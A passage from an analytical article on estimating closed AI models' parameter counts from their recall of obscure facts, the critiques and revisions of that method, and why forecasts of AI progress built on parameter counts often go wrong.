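A tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 percentage points to the score, and a doubling adds 4.8. R², the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for, is 0.91. Rearranging the formula gives a size for any score:

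N = 10^((score − 0.242) / 0.159)

For GPT-5.5, which scored 82.6%, the calculation has three steps:

- Subtract 0.242 from 0.826, which leaves 0.584.
- Divide by 0.159 to get 3.67.
- Raise 10 to that power, which gives about 4,700 billion, or 4.7 trillion parameters.

The 90% prediction interval runs from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters, a factor of 3.2 on either side of the estimate. It is this wide because small differences in score correspond to large differences in size. One extra percentage point raises the estimate by 16%, and 8 extra points multiply it by 3.2.

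Li tested the line by leaving out one open-weight model at a time, refitting the line to the other 92 and predicting the missing model's size. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.48. Of the 93 predictions, 72% were within a factor of two of the true size and 86% were within a factor of three. From the models' scores, the formula above estimates about 640 billion parameters for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion, and 17 billion for Llama 3 8B, about twice its true size.

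The estimates depend entirely on the pattern among open-weight models. The bits-per-parameter measurements explain why recall should grow with size, but they aren't used in the calculation. Of the 93 models, only DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 models have a trillion parameters or more. GPT-5.5 scores higher than all of these, so its estimate extrapolates beyond the data. Adding Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would be useful.

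### Recall has not improved with time

An estimate of a model's size from its test scores will be wrong if newer models score higher at the same size. Li tested for this on 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. After allowing for size, scores rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If recall followed the densing law, under which the size needed for a given ability halves every three and a half months, scores would have risen by about 1.3 points a month.

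Benjamin and Lawrence repeated this test on the April data, allowing for differences between developers and between model families, and found no trend in any version of it. They dispute only Li's claim to have falsified the densing law, which was never meant to cover recall of obscure facts.

Li also tried to predict size from scores that developers had published for four well-known tests. The last column of the table shows how fast scores rose among models of the same size:

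| Test | Models | R² with size | R² of Li's questions on the same models | Gain per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.03 points |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 30 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 25 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 30 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1.99 points |

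SimpleQA, the only purely factual test of the four, predicts size almost as well as Li's questions, and its scores at a given size likewise don't rise over time, though this is based on only ten models. On GPQA Diamond, scores for models of the same size rose about 24 points a year, so a formula fitted to one year's models would greatly overestimate the size of the next year's.

Distillation can also improve reasoning without improving recall. Training Llama 3.3 70B on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions raised its GPQA Diamond score by almost 15 points, but its score on Li's questions rose only from 56.8% to 57.2%.

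What a model remembers still depends on its training text. For 78 of the Wikidata questions, Li compared how many models knew the answer with how often people viewed the subject's English Wikipedia page, and found a correlation of 0.77. A model trained on more text about obscure subjects would therefore look larger than it is. Newer models may increasingly look smaller than they are. A commenter on *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Benjamin and Lawrence's post on the forum LessWrong, expects developers to lose interest in teaching models very obscure facts, since doing so has little commercial value.

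### Total or active parameters?

Because every expert can store facts, an MoE model's recall should depend more on its total parameter count than on its active count. Among the 41 MoE models in the revised study, R² is 0.67 for total parameters and 0.41 for active ones.

Benjamin and Lawrence warn that this gap is partly an artefact. In the April data, R² was 0.79 for total parameters and 0.51 for active ones, but most of the MoE models had between 10 and 40 billion active parameters. A quantity that varies so little can't explain much of the variation in scores, even if it matters. The errors in predicted size give a fairer comparison. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.49 using total parameters and 1.69 using active ones, which is only 13% worse.

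They still conclude that the total is the right count to use. DeepSeek-V3, for example, scored 68.8%, close to the 67% that a line Li fitted to dense models alone predicts for a model with 671 billion parameters, DeepSeek-V3's total. The same line predicts about 48% for a model with 37 billion, its active count.

Mixtral 8x7B did even better for its size. It scored 53.3%, which corresponds to 68 billion parameters on the line for all models. It has 46.7 billion parameters in total, of which 12.9 billion are active. The gap between 68 billion and the actual total is well within the method's normal error, but the square-root rule gives 24.5 billion, which is much too low for recall.

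### The problems with the April version

In April, Li fitted the line to 89 models and scored answers differently. A model gained a point for a correct answer, lost a point for a wrong one and scored zero if it declined to answer. A small model that guessed at everything could therefore get a negative score in the harder tiers. Li wrote that these scores were left negative, but Benjamin and Lawrence found that the code had raised them to zero.

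This floor at zero mainly affected small models' scores, but it also changed the size estimates for large models. Models with under a billion parameters averaged about 5% with the floor and −39% without it, while those with over 500 billion averaged 57% with it and 51% without. Raising the small models' scores made the line flatter, so each extra point implied a larger increase in size. A 10-point lead implied 4.8 times as many parameters with the floor and 2.3 times as many without it.

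Benjamin and Lawrence also judged 131 of the 1,400 questions (9.4%) to be ambiguous or wrong. Most were about a person or place that shares a name with others. One question, about which country Cape Simpson is in, accepted only Greenland, though there are also Cape Simpsons in Alaska and Antarctica. In another, the accepted answer for a database researcher's field was programming languages, so a model that answered correctly would have lost a point.

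Removing the floor and the faulty questions had a large effect on the estimates:

| Model | True size | Li, April 2026 | Benjamin and Lawrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | secret | 9.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion |
| GPT-5 | secret | 4.1 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | secret | 4.0 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.04 trillion | 3.1 trillion | 0.68 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 589 billion | 564 billion |
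| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 424 billion | 760 billion |

The corrected line gives better size estimates for DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.5, which the April line overestimated by a factor of three. But across all models of known size, removing the floor made the fit worse. R² fell from 0.917 to 0.815, and the 90% interval widened from a factor of 3.0 in either direction to 5.7. A commenter on the post asked why the version without the floor should count as more correct, given that any scoring formula is arbitrary and this version predicts known sizes less well.

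That objection would be fair if Benjamin and Lawrence treated 1.5 trillion as the true size of GPT-5.5, but they present the gap between 9.7 trillion and 1.5 trillion as evidence that the method is too sensitive to choices of this kind. They still consider the basic idea sound, and the link between recall and size held up in every check they made.

### Li's reply

Li accepted the criticism in a comment signed with his name and posted from the account bojieli. An AI agent had produced the paper, code and questions in about four days, and nobody had reviewed them. He then listed the estimates for GPT-5.5 under different scoring rules, with R² in brackets:

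| Points lost for a wrong answer | Floor at zero | Line fitted to all open-weight models | Line fitted to MoE models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | makes no difference | 7.6 trillion (0.91) | 10.4 trillion (0.67) |
| 0.5 | yes | 8.3 trillion (0.92) | 8.4 trillion (0.78) |
| 0.5 | no | 3.1 trillion (0.88) | 4.2 trillion (0.83) |
| 1 | yes (April version) | 8.8 trillion (0.92) | 7.8 trillion (0.79) |
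| 1 | no | 1.9 trillion (0.78) | 2.6 trillion (0.80) |

The April version's estimate for GPT-5.5 is 8.8 trillion parameters without extended reasoning and 9.7 trillion, the widely quoted figure, with it. Removing only the floor lowers the 8.8 trillion estimate to 1.9 trillion, so the floor affected the estimate much more than the faulty questions did.

Li wrote that he had chosen his scoring rule by maximising R² for open-weight models. In his list, however, the April rule has a slightly lower R² (0.917) than deducting half a point with the floor (0.920), which puts GPT-5.5 at 8.3 trillion parameters. Among MoE models, which GPT-5.5 probably resembles more, the best-fitting rule in the table gives 4.2 trillion, so R² doesn't settle which estimate to use. Benjamin and Lawrence replied that deducting a quarter of a point fitted the known models even better, but gave sizes for closed models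 that they thought seemed too low. Li concluded that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models" for now.

### The revised estimates

For the revision, Li stopped deducting points for wrong answers, which makes the floor irrelevant. He also removed 89 ambiguous questions, leaving 1,311, and reported ranges along with the estimates:

| Model | Score | Estimated size | 90% interval |
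|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 3.0 trillion | 0.9 to 9.6 trillion |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 76.5% | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 75.1% | 1.6 trillion | 0.5 to 5.1 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 236 billion | 74 to 753 billion |

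The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had been 5.3 trillion parameters in April. Li left Gemini 3.1 Pro out of the main table because he had used it to sort the questions. Tier 6 consists of questions that Gemini got right and the smaller models got wrong, so its score on that tier is high by design.

The estimates still varied under the simpler rule of scoring without a penalty. Li's reply used that rule and estimated 7.6 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, but the estimate later fell to 4.7 trillion. Removing the ambiguous questions changed the estimates for leading models by less than 5%, so most of the fall probably comes from other changes, such as the choice of models used to fit the line.

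Li's published software doesn't match the revised paper either. Its instructions give a line with a slope of 0.149 and an intercept of 0.218, which would put GPT-5.5, with its score of 82.6%, at about 12 trillion parameters. In the sample output, GPT-4.1 scores 63.9% and has an estimated 400 billion parameters, but the paper reports 77.2% and 2.2 trillion. The paper is also inconsistent about NVIDIA's Nemotron 70B. Its text gives an estimate of about 490 billion parameters, but its results table has 86 billion, which is what the formula gives.

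### Models that decline to answer

Li's estimates for Claude Opus fall from 1.6 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, but the model may not have shrunk. Later Opus models decline to answer far more often when unsure, and Li's revised scoring counts "I don't know" as ignorance even if the model has stored the answer. He therefore calls his estimates for such models lower bounds.

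Developers differ greatly in how they train models to handle doubt. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 failed to answer a question in the three hardest tiers correctly, it gave a wrong answer 98% to 99% of the time. Claude models did so 11% of the time on average and otherwise declined to answer. Guesses are sometimes right, through luck or partial knowledge, so scoring without a penalty for wrong answers favours GPT-4.1. Deducting two points for each wrong answer would lower GPT-4.1's estimated size from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion parameters and raise that of Claude Opus 4.7, without reasoning, from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion, reversing their order.

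Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 show how large the resulting errors can be. The two models are probably the same size, since Anthropic described 4.1 as a post-training update, which normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged. They also gave the same wrong answer to eight of the nine questions that both got wrong, which suggests a common origin, because separately trained models almost never give the same wrong answer about a rare fact. Yet the revised formula gives about 49 billion parameters for Opus 4 without reasoning and about 850 billion for Opus 4.1 with reasoning. Refusals and reasoning settings can evidently change the estimate 17-fold.

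A developer could also manipulate the result by training a model to decline obscure questions or training it on the published answers. Li's project includes a document on how little it would take a company to do this. It also proposes a second version that would withhold some questions and give a range that allows for refusals.

### Checks against known sizes

Grok provides the only good check of these estimates on a closed model, because Musk has said that Grok-3 and Grok-4 each have 3 trillion parameters. Li's revised estimates are 2.1 trillion for Grok-3 and 2.0 trillion for Grok-4. Both are about a third below Musk's figure, which is still well within their intervals of 0.6 to more than 6 trillion. As with Thompson's estimate, this is one success rather than two because the models share a base, and any size within a tenfold range would have counted.

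Open-weight models provide harder tests, and some of the newest ones go badly wrong:

| Model | True size | Size from Li's revised line |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 1.5 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without reasoning | 1.6 trillion | 181 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 1.6 trillion | 2.2 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 58 billion |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 113 billion |
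| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 35 billion |

DeepSeek's V4 Pro is almost six times as large as V4 Flash. If DeepSeek had kept both models closed, an outsider who tested them without reasoning would have concluded that Flash was eight times as large as Pro. Each model's true size also falls outside the 90% interval for its estimate. Turning reasoning on raised Pro's score by 17 points, more than for any other model in the study. Across 30 pairs of models tested with and without reasoning, the average gain was 2.3 points, and some scores fell.

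The twofold difference between the estimates for Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B most likely comes from post-training. The method is more accurate on average than in these examples, but a closed model may well be one of the exceptions, and an outsider could not tell.

### All the estimates side by side

The table lists the published figures for three closed models. Brackets show a range where the source gives one or the method's usual error implies one.

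| Basis of the figure | GPT-4o | Claude Opus | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press articles (Ben Abacha and colleagues) | 200 billion | – | – |
| Rumoured size of GPT-4, applied to GPT-4o (Tunguz) | 1.8 trillion | – | – |
| Musk's remark | – | 5 trillion, version not stated | – |
| Mixed evidence (Thompson) | – | about 5 trillion for 4.6 | – |
| Speed and price (Erdil) | 200 billion (100 to 400 billion) | – | – |
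| Price alone (Premoli and colleagues) | – | 46 trillion for 4.6 and 4.7 (14 to 150 trillion) | – |
| Recall (Li, April 2026) | 720 billion (0.2 to 2.2 trillion) | 5.3 trillion for 4.6 (1.8 to 15.8 trillion) | 9.7 trillion (3.2 to 29 trillion) |
| Recall, corrected (Benjamin and Lawrence) | – | 1.4 trillion for 4.6 (0.2 to 8.0 trillion) | 1.5 trillion (0.3 to 8.3 trillion) |
| Recall, revised (Li) | 390 billion (0.1 to 1.2 trillion) | 1.6 trillion for 4.6 (0.5 to 5.1 trillion) | 4.7 trillion (1.5 to 15.1 trillion) |

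The last figure for GPT-4o comes from applying the revised formula to its score of 65.4%.

GPT-4o has the best-supported estimate of the three. Erdil and Li used unrelated evidence, but their ranges overlap between about 120 and 400 billion parameters. GPT-4o also scored slightly lower on Li's questions than DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion. A total of a few hundred billion is plausible, and 1.8 trillion is unlikely.

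Li's April estimate of 5.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to support the 5 trillion from Thompson and Musk, but the estimate no longer matched that figure after the scoring changed. The revised interval still just includes 5 trillion, and the model may be larger than estimated if it declined questions it could have answered. The price-based figure of 46 trillion is far outside all three recall intervals.

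The three figures for GPT-5.5 all come from one set of questions, so they aren't independent estimates. Comparing GPT-5.5 with open-weight models is more informative because it doesn't rely on extrapolation. GPT-5.5 answered 67% of the tier 6 questions correctly without reasoning, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 46% correctly with reasoning and 16.5% without. GPT-5.5 therefore probably has well over a trillion parameters, unless OpenAI's training text covered obscure facts much better than DeepSeek's.

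GPT-4's score of 68.6% gives an estimate of about 620 billion parameters, with an interval of 0.2 to 2.0 trillion, so the rumoured 1.8 trillion is possible but near the top of the range. Li's results table lists the rumoured figure in the column for known sizes. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 62.2%, which gives about 245 billion. If the 20 billion reported in the withdrawn CodeFusion paper is correct, that estimate is about twelve times too high, a larger overestimate than any in the table above. The model's narrow width nearly rules out a dense model of 245 billion parameters, so if the recall estimate is even roughly right, GPT-3.5-turbo was probably a mixture-of-experts model.

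## What goes wrong when forecasts rest on parameter counts?

People forecast AI progress from parameter counts in three main ways. Some extrapolate past growth in model size, some compare a model's parameters with the synapses in a human brain, and some judge an upcoming model by its announced size. All three methods depend on a stable link between size and ability, but that link has changed several times since 2020. They also require accurate parameter counts, which outsiders rarely have for closed models.

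### Extending the growth in model size

OpenAI's models grew about 1,500-fold in parameter count in the two years from GPT-1 to GPT-3. Anyone who extended that rate from mid-2020 would have expected a model with about 4,000 trillion parameters by March 2023, but GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month, reportedly has 1.8 trillion.

Measuring from GPT-3 to GPT-4 instead gives a slower rate of about tenfold in 33 months. At that rate, the largest models would have reached 8 trillion parameters by December 2024, which Erdil rounds to "close to 10 trillion". He estimated that the largest leading models at that time had only about 400 billion, so the projection was about 20 times too high. The best open-weight models, Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion), did better than the original GPT-4 on an index of many tests despite being smaller.

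DeepMind's scaling law, overtraining, distillation and longer reasoning all pushed model sizes down. Erdil adds that demand after ChatGPT's release overwhelmed providers, which made cheap models more valuable. Developers had also begun generating better training text, which let them use more compute without building a larger model. A chart of past model sizes would not have shown any of this in advance.

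Sizes have since risen again, at least by total parameters:

| Model | Date | Total | Active | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | published |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion | 280 billion | SemiAnalysis |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | published |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | published |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 3 trillion | unknown | Musk |
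| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | published |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | published |
| Grok 4.8 | in testing, December 2026 | 2.5 trillion | unknown | Musk |

Kimi K3 overtook DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the largest open-weight model so far, according to Caixin's *Kimi发2.8万亿参数模型K3 称是最大开源模型* (2026). Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI, its developer, said the model's performance approaches that of Anthropic's Fable. Kimi K3 has seven times as many total parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, released two years earlier, but only a quarter as many active ones. A forecaster comparing these two models could therefore project a steep rise from total parameters or a steep fall from active parameters.

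Forecasts also depend on where the series starts. The research firm Omdia found that the largest models had grown by only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than 100-fold between 2019 and 2021. Omdia's *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026) attributes much of the slowdown to agents, which get some of their ability from using other software. But 5% a year adds up to only 28% over five years, so the series must start at more than a trillion parameters. The largest dense model in early 2022 had 530 billion, so Omdia's series probably starts with an early mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. A series of dense models, or of active parameters, would look quite different.

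Erdil expected models to start growing again. He gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation, due in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. He also gave a 60% chance that the largest sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years. The first forecast is still hard to score because OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the sizes of their 2025 models, though Grok-3 fits it by Musk's account.

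OpenAI's experience that year also shows that a larger model is not necessarily better. GPT-4.5, then its largest chat model, disappointed many people. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. According to the same article, each GPT had been roughly 100 times as large as the one before until GPT-5 broke the pattern. For GPT-4, that figure matches the increase in training compute but not in parameters, since its reported parameter count is only ten times GPT-3's.

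### Comparing parameters with synapses

When Moonshot released Kimi K3, a company representative compared parameters to neural connections in the human brain and said that more parameters "can raise the upper bound of capability" (Zhang, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases ‘world’s largest open-source model’ Kimi K3*). The best-known forecast to use this comparison is a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, and wrote the report at its request.

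Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated the model's size from the brain's computation:

- She put the brain at about 10¹⁵ operations per second and assumed that a model would need ten times as many, because AI designs seemed less efficient.
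- Most neural networks perform between 1 and 100 operations per parameter each time they process an input.
- She assumed that the model would process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second, based on how often synapses fire, how fast people speak and read, and how quickly they react.
- Dividing the first figure by the other two gives between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Her central estimate was 3 × 10¹⁴, or 300 trillion, which is slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain.

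This is about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3 and 107 times the size of Kimi K3. The size then went into a formula for training compute:

training compute = F × H × K × P^0.8

F is the number of operations the model performs to process what a person would in one second. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^0.8 is the number of training examples a model of that size needs. H is the length of each example, in seconds of human experience. It could be one second for predicting a word, or years for a skill that takes years to judge.

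The report combined six "anchors", which are different ways to estimate the compute required. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* lists Cotra's median and weight for each:

| Anchor | Parameters assumed | Median training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation over all of evolution | not used | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| Computation in one childhood | not used | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short examples | about 300 trillion | 10³² FLOP | 15% |
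| Neural network, medium examples | about 300 trillion | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long examples | about 300 trillion | 10³⁷ FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | one per byte of the human genome | 10³³ FLOP | 10% |

Cotra reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low. She combined the result with forecasts of chip prices, spending and better training methods, and estimated about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, with a median date of about 2050.

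Three quarters of the weight depended on a parameter count. The genome anchor and the neural network anchor with long examples assume the same brain-like computation and similarly long examples, so they differ mainly in the number of parameters. That difference changes the compute required by a factor of 10,000. Within the neural network anchors, the range for the parameter count P also covers a factor of 10,000, which changes compute by a factor of about 1,600 when raised to the power of 0.8.

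Cotra herself wrote that computation is easier to compare across designs than parameter count, and that mixture-of-experts (MoE) models don't follow the usual ratio between the two. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a later MoE model, performs about 0.06 operations per stored parameter for each token, far below the lowest ratio she considered, which was 1.

DeepMind's 2022 scaling law also contradicted the report's assumption, based largely on Kaplan and colleagues' results, that the data needed grows as P^0.8. DeepMind found that it should grow in proportion to P. A commenter on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives the report's median data requirement as 22 trillion examples. At DeepMind's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 300 trillion parameters would need 6,000 trillion. DeepMind had found a way to reach a given loss with less compute, yet the discovery delays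 the forecast because the forecast fixes the model's size in advance.

Another commenter argued that the brain is the wrong guide to model size. An animal would need a longer life or faster senses to get more training data, so evolution may have made up for scarce data with a larger brain. A developer with plenty of text could then match the brain with a much smaller model. A third commenter replied that people learn language from far fewer words than models do, and that learning quickly is the most important part of intelligence. Both arguments are plausible, but they lead to opposite conclusions about how large a model has to be. The commenters also disagreed with Cotra about the size of the brain, which one of them put at 10 trillion parameters.

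Other critics rejected the whole approach. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (Yudkowsky, 2021) opens with the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 prediction that human-level AI would arrive around 2010. Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. Karnofsky replied to such critics in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He accepted most of the specific weaknesses but defended the method as a way to set limits on the date.

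The largest error in Cotra's forecast was its assumption about how quickly training methods would improve. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 review, compares the forecast with data from Epoch AI. Cotra was roughly right about spending and chip prices, but she assumed that training methods would become only about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when they actually became about three times as efficient. Tom Davidson's 2023 revision added the effect of AI on AI research and moved the median from 2053 to 2043, but it kept a similarly slow rate of progress in methods. With Epoch AI's figures, his model gives 2030. The review also found that Cotra's result would hardly change if it used only the anchor based on a human brain and training examples lasting hours to days.

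The comparison with synapses therefore caused only a limited error in the forecast date, mostly because high and low anchors cancelled out. But it is still poor evidence of how large a model has to be. No publicly known model is within a factor of 30 of Cotra's central size estimate, yet by early 2026 the best ones could do many software tasks that take people hours. Her estimate could still prove right for the kind of model she had in mind, since no model had yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

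By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median to 2040, partly because she had come to think that automating AI research would be enough and that a smaller model could do it. Later forecasts mostly don't use brain size. The AI Futures Model originally relied on how long a programming task AI can complete, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes a version that also uses AI's effect on productivity and on revenue. Cotra, now at the evaluation group METR, also uses task length, according to AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months*.

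### Judging a model by its announced size

Elon Musk announces the sizes of his Grok models more openly than most of his competitors do, sometimes long before release. These are the sizes he has given:

| Model | Parameters | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 and Grok-4 | 3 trillion | released in 2025 |
| Grok 4.2 | 0.5 trillion | released |
| Grok 4.5 | 1.5 trillion | released in July 2026 |
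| Grok 4.8 | 2.5 trillion | in testing |
| Grok 5 | 6 or 10 trillion | not released |

Parameter counts don't predict how these models rank in capability. Grok 4.5 has half as many parameters as Grok-4, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*, but Axios described it at launch as the company's smartest model yet. In the company's own tests, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks, but not the largest and newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

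Musk announced at an investor conference in November 2025 that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, come out in early 2026 and be "the smartest AI in the world by a significant margin", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. He put the chance that it would reach human-level intelligence at 10%. The article includes a social-media post that concludes from the doubled size that Grok 5 "was trained on double the data", which doesn't follow because developers choose the amount of data separately. Without more text, going from 3 to 6 trillion parameters would lower the loss by only about 0.005 under the corrected scaling formula, even if every parameter were active.

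In April 2026, Musk said his company was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. He didn't say which would become Grok 5. By 7 December the company had released neither model and had not published a final size, active parameter count or training compute, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元.

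Smaller versions have done well in the meantime. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* reports that Grok 4.6 was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind Claude Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026) reports that the two models tied for first place on the tester's index of agent tasks, with 59 points each.

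Musk's forecasts have been less reliable than his models:

- In August he predicted that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models". In September he rated it about equal to Claude Opus 5.0 and said that Grok 4.9 might reach the level of Fable, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026).
- In November he said that Grok 4.8 was not as good as Claude Opus 5.5. He thought Grok 5 should beat it, perhaps in two or three months.

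If Grok 5 takes the lead, its size may not be the reason. Musk plans to train it on 25 years of data from his rocket company, SpaceX, and his engineers spent six to eight months rewriting the training software. A disappointing result would be just as hard to interpret. The delay has already made the forecast less likely to come true, because a model that would have led in early 2026 now has to beat competitors that have improved for most of a year. A forecast based on the announced size could not have allowed for that delay.

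### How an error in size becomes an error in time

Forecasters often use a model's parameter count to estimate its training compute with C ≈ 6ND, then ask when compute will reach some higher level. For GPT-4, using the reported total parameter count instead of the active count raises the estimate from 2.2 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of 6.4.

The compute behind leading models grows about 3.6-fold a year, by the Epoch AI figures that Astral Codex Ten uses. An error can therefore be stated as months of growth:

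months = 12 × ln(error factor) / ln(3.6)

| Error factor | Where it could come from | Months of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Li's April size for GPT-5.5 instead of the revised one | 7 |
| 3 | Limit of a "confident" entry in Epoch AI's database | 10 |
| 6.4 | GPT-4's total instead of its active parameters | 17 |
| 10 | Top instead of bottom of Li's revised range for GPT-5.5 | 22 |
| 31 | Limit of a "speculative" entry in Epoch AI's database | 32 |

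A size estimate whose upper bound is ten times its lower bound thus leaves nearly two years of uncertainty, even if everything else is certain. That is more than half the period of a three-year forecast. The mistake in the first row is easy to make because Thompson repeats Li's April figure of 9.7 trillion parameters as a cross-check when explaining his own size estimates. The database limits come from Our World in Data, which also lists a middle grade, "likely", with a factor of ten in either direction.

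An error shifts a forecast less if the forecast also accounts for better training methods. Effective compute, which combines compute with these improvements, grows about 10.7-fold a year, so a tenfold error shifts the forecast by just under 12 months.

The forecast error grows if the wrong figure also sets the rate of growth. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, training compute rose about 70-fold in 33 months. With the mistaken figure for GPT-4, it appears to have risen about 450-fold. Extending each trend for another 33 months, to December 2025, gives 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP with the correct figure and 6.3 × 10²⁸ with the mistaken one. The error grows from a factor of 6.4 to a factor of 41 because it affects both the starting point and the slope.

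Even a correct total parameter count can lead to a large error in estimated compute if the active count is a guess. In the comments on *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong post, one person estimates model sizes from the hardware developers are likely to use. The commenter suggests that OpenAI's Spud might have 6 to 7 trillion parameters because it has to fit in a server rack with 14 to 20 terabytes of memory, though the same rack could hold 12 to 15 trillion at 4-bit precision. The commenter puts Claude Mythos at perhaps 10 trillion and assumes that about one parameter in eight is active, as in GPT-4. Another commenter questions that ratio, since many open-weight models now use about one in 30. At 10 trillion total parameters, the first ratio gives 1.25 trillion active parameters and the second about 330 billion. With the same training text, the higher count would require almost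 four times as much compute, a difference equal to about a year of growth.

These uncertainties also affect regulation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists Aramco's Metabrain at 1.1 × 10²⁵, a low-precision estimate based on its parameter count and amount of training text. If the true parameter count were 10% smaller, the model would fall just below the threshold. For Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Epoch AI estimated compute from test scores. Those estimates are reasonable guesses, but using them to show that compute predicts test scores would be circular.

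The 6ND formula for training compute is also becoming less reliable. 新智元 reports that, according to the Chinese developer Zhipu, GLM-5.4 has 750 billion parameters but performs like models with 2 to 3 trillion. The model passes text through some of its layers more than once. Each pass adds computation but no parameters, so 6ND underestimates the training compute of such a model even when N is the correct number of active parameters.

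### When size is a sound basis for a forecast

Parameter counts are most useful for forecasting what it takes to run a model. Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes at 4-bit precision, so it needs at least 18 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Anyone may download it, but few people could run it at home. Size also affects how easily someone could steal a closed model. Copying 1.4 terabytes takes about three hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, while copying a 4-billion-parameter model at the same precision would take 16 seconds. Forecasts of who will be able to run or copy a model should therefore start from its total parameter count and precision.

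The same is true of demand for chips. Omdia expects mid-sized models to increase demand for mid-range processors and to keep older ones in service. Serving cost can also limit how large models become. Erdil estimated in 2024 that a scaled-up GPT-4 with around 100 trillion parameters could run on existing hardware at about $3,000 per million output tokens. He guessed that most customers would do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reasons for longer, and the sizes announced since then fit that guess.

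Forecasting a model's ability from its size is harder, but not always wrong. Some forecasters treat a much larger pretraining run as an early sign of progress, and they took the rumoured size of Claude Mythos as evidence that scaling up still works. A larger run is a reasonable sign if the developer increases the training text as well as the model, keeps a recipe that has worked at smaller sizes, and discloses the active parameter count. Post-training and longer reasoning can then build on a better base model. Erdil also expects larger models to gain more from long reasoning, because smaller ones may lose track of a long text or miss complex patterns. When the amount of training text and the active parameter count are unknown, an announced size mainly shows that the developer has a lot of hardware.

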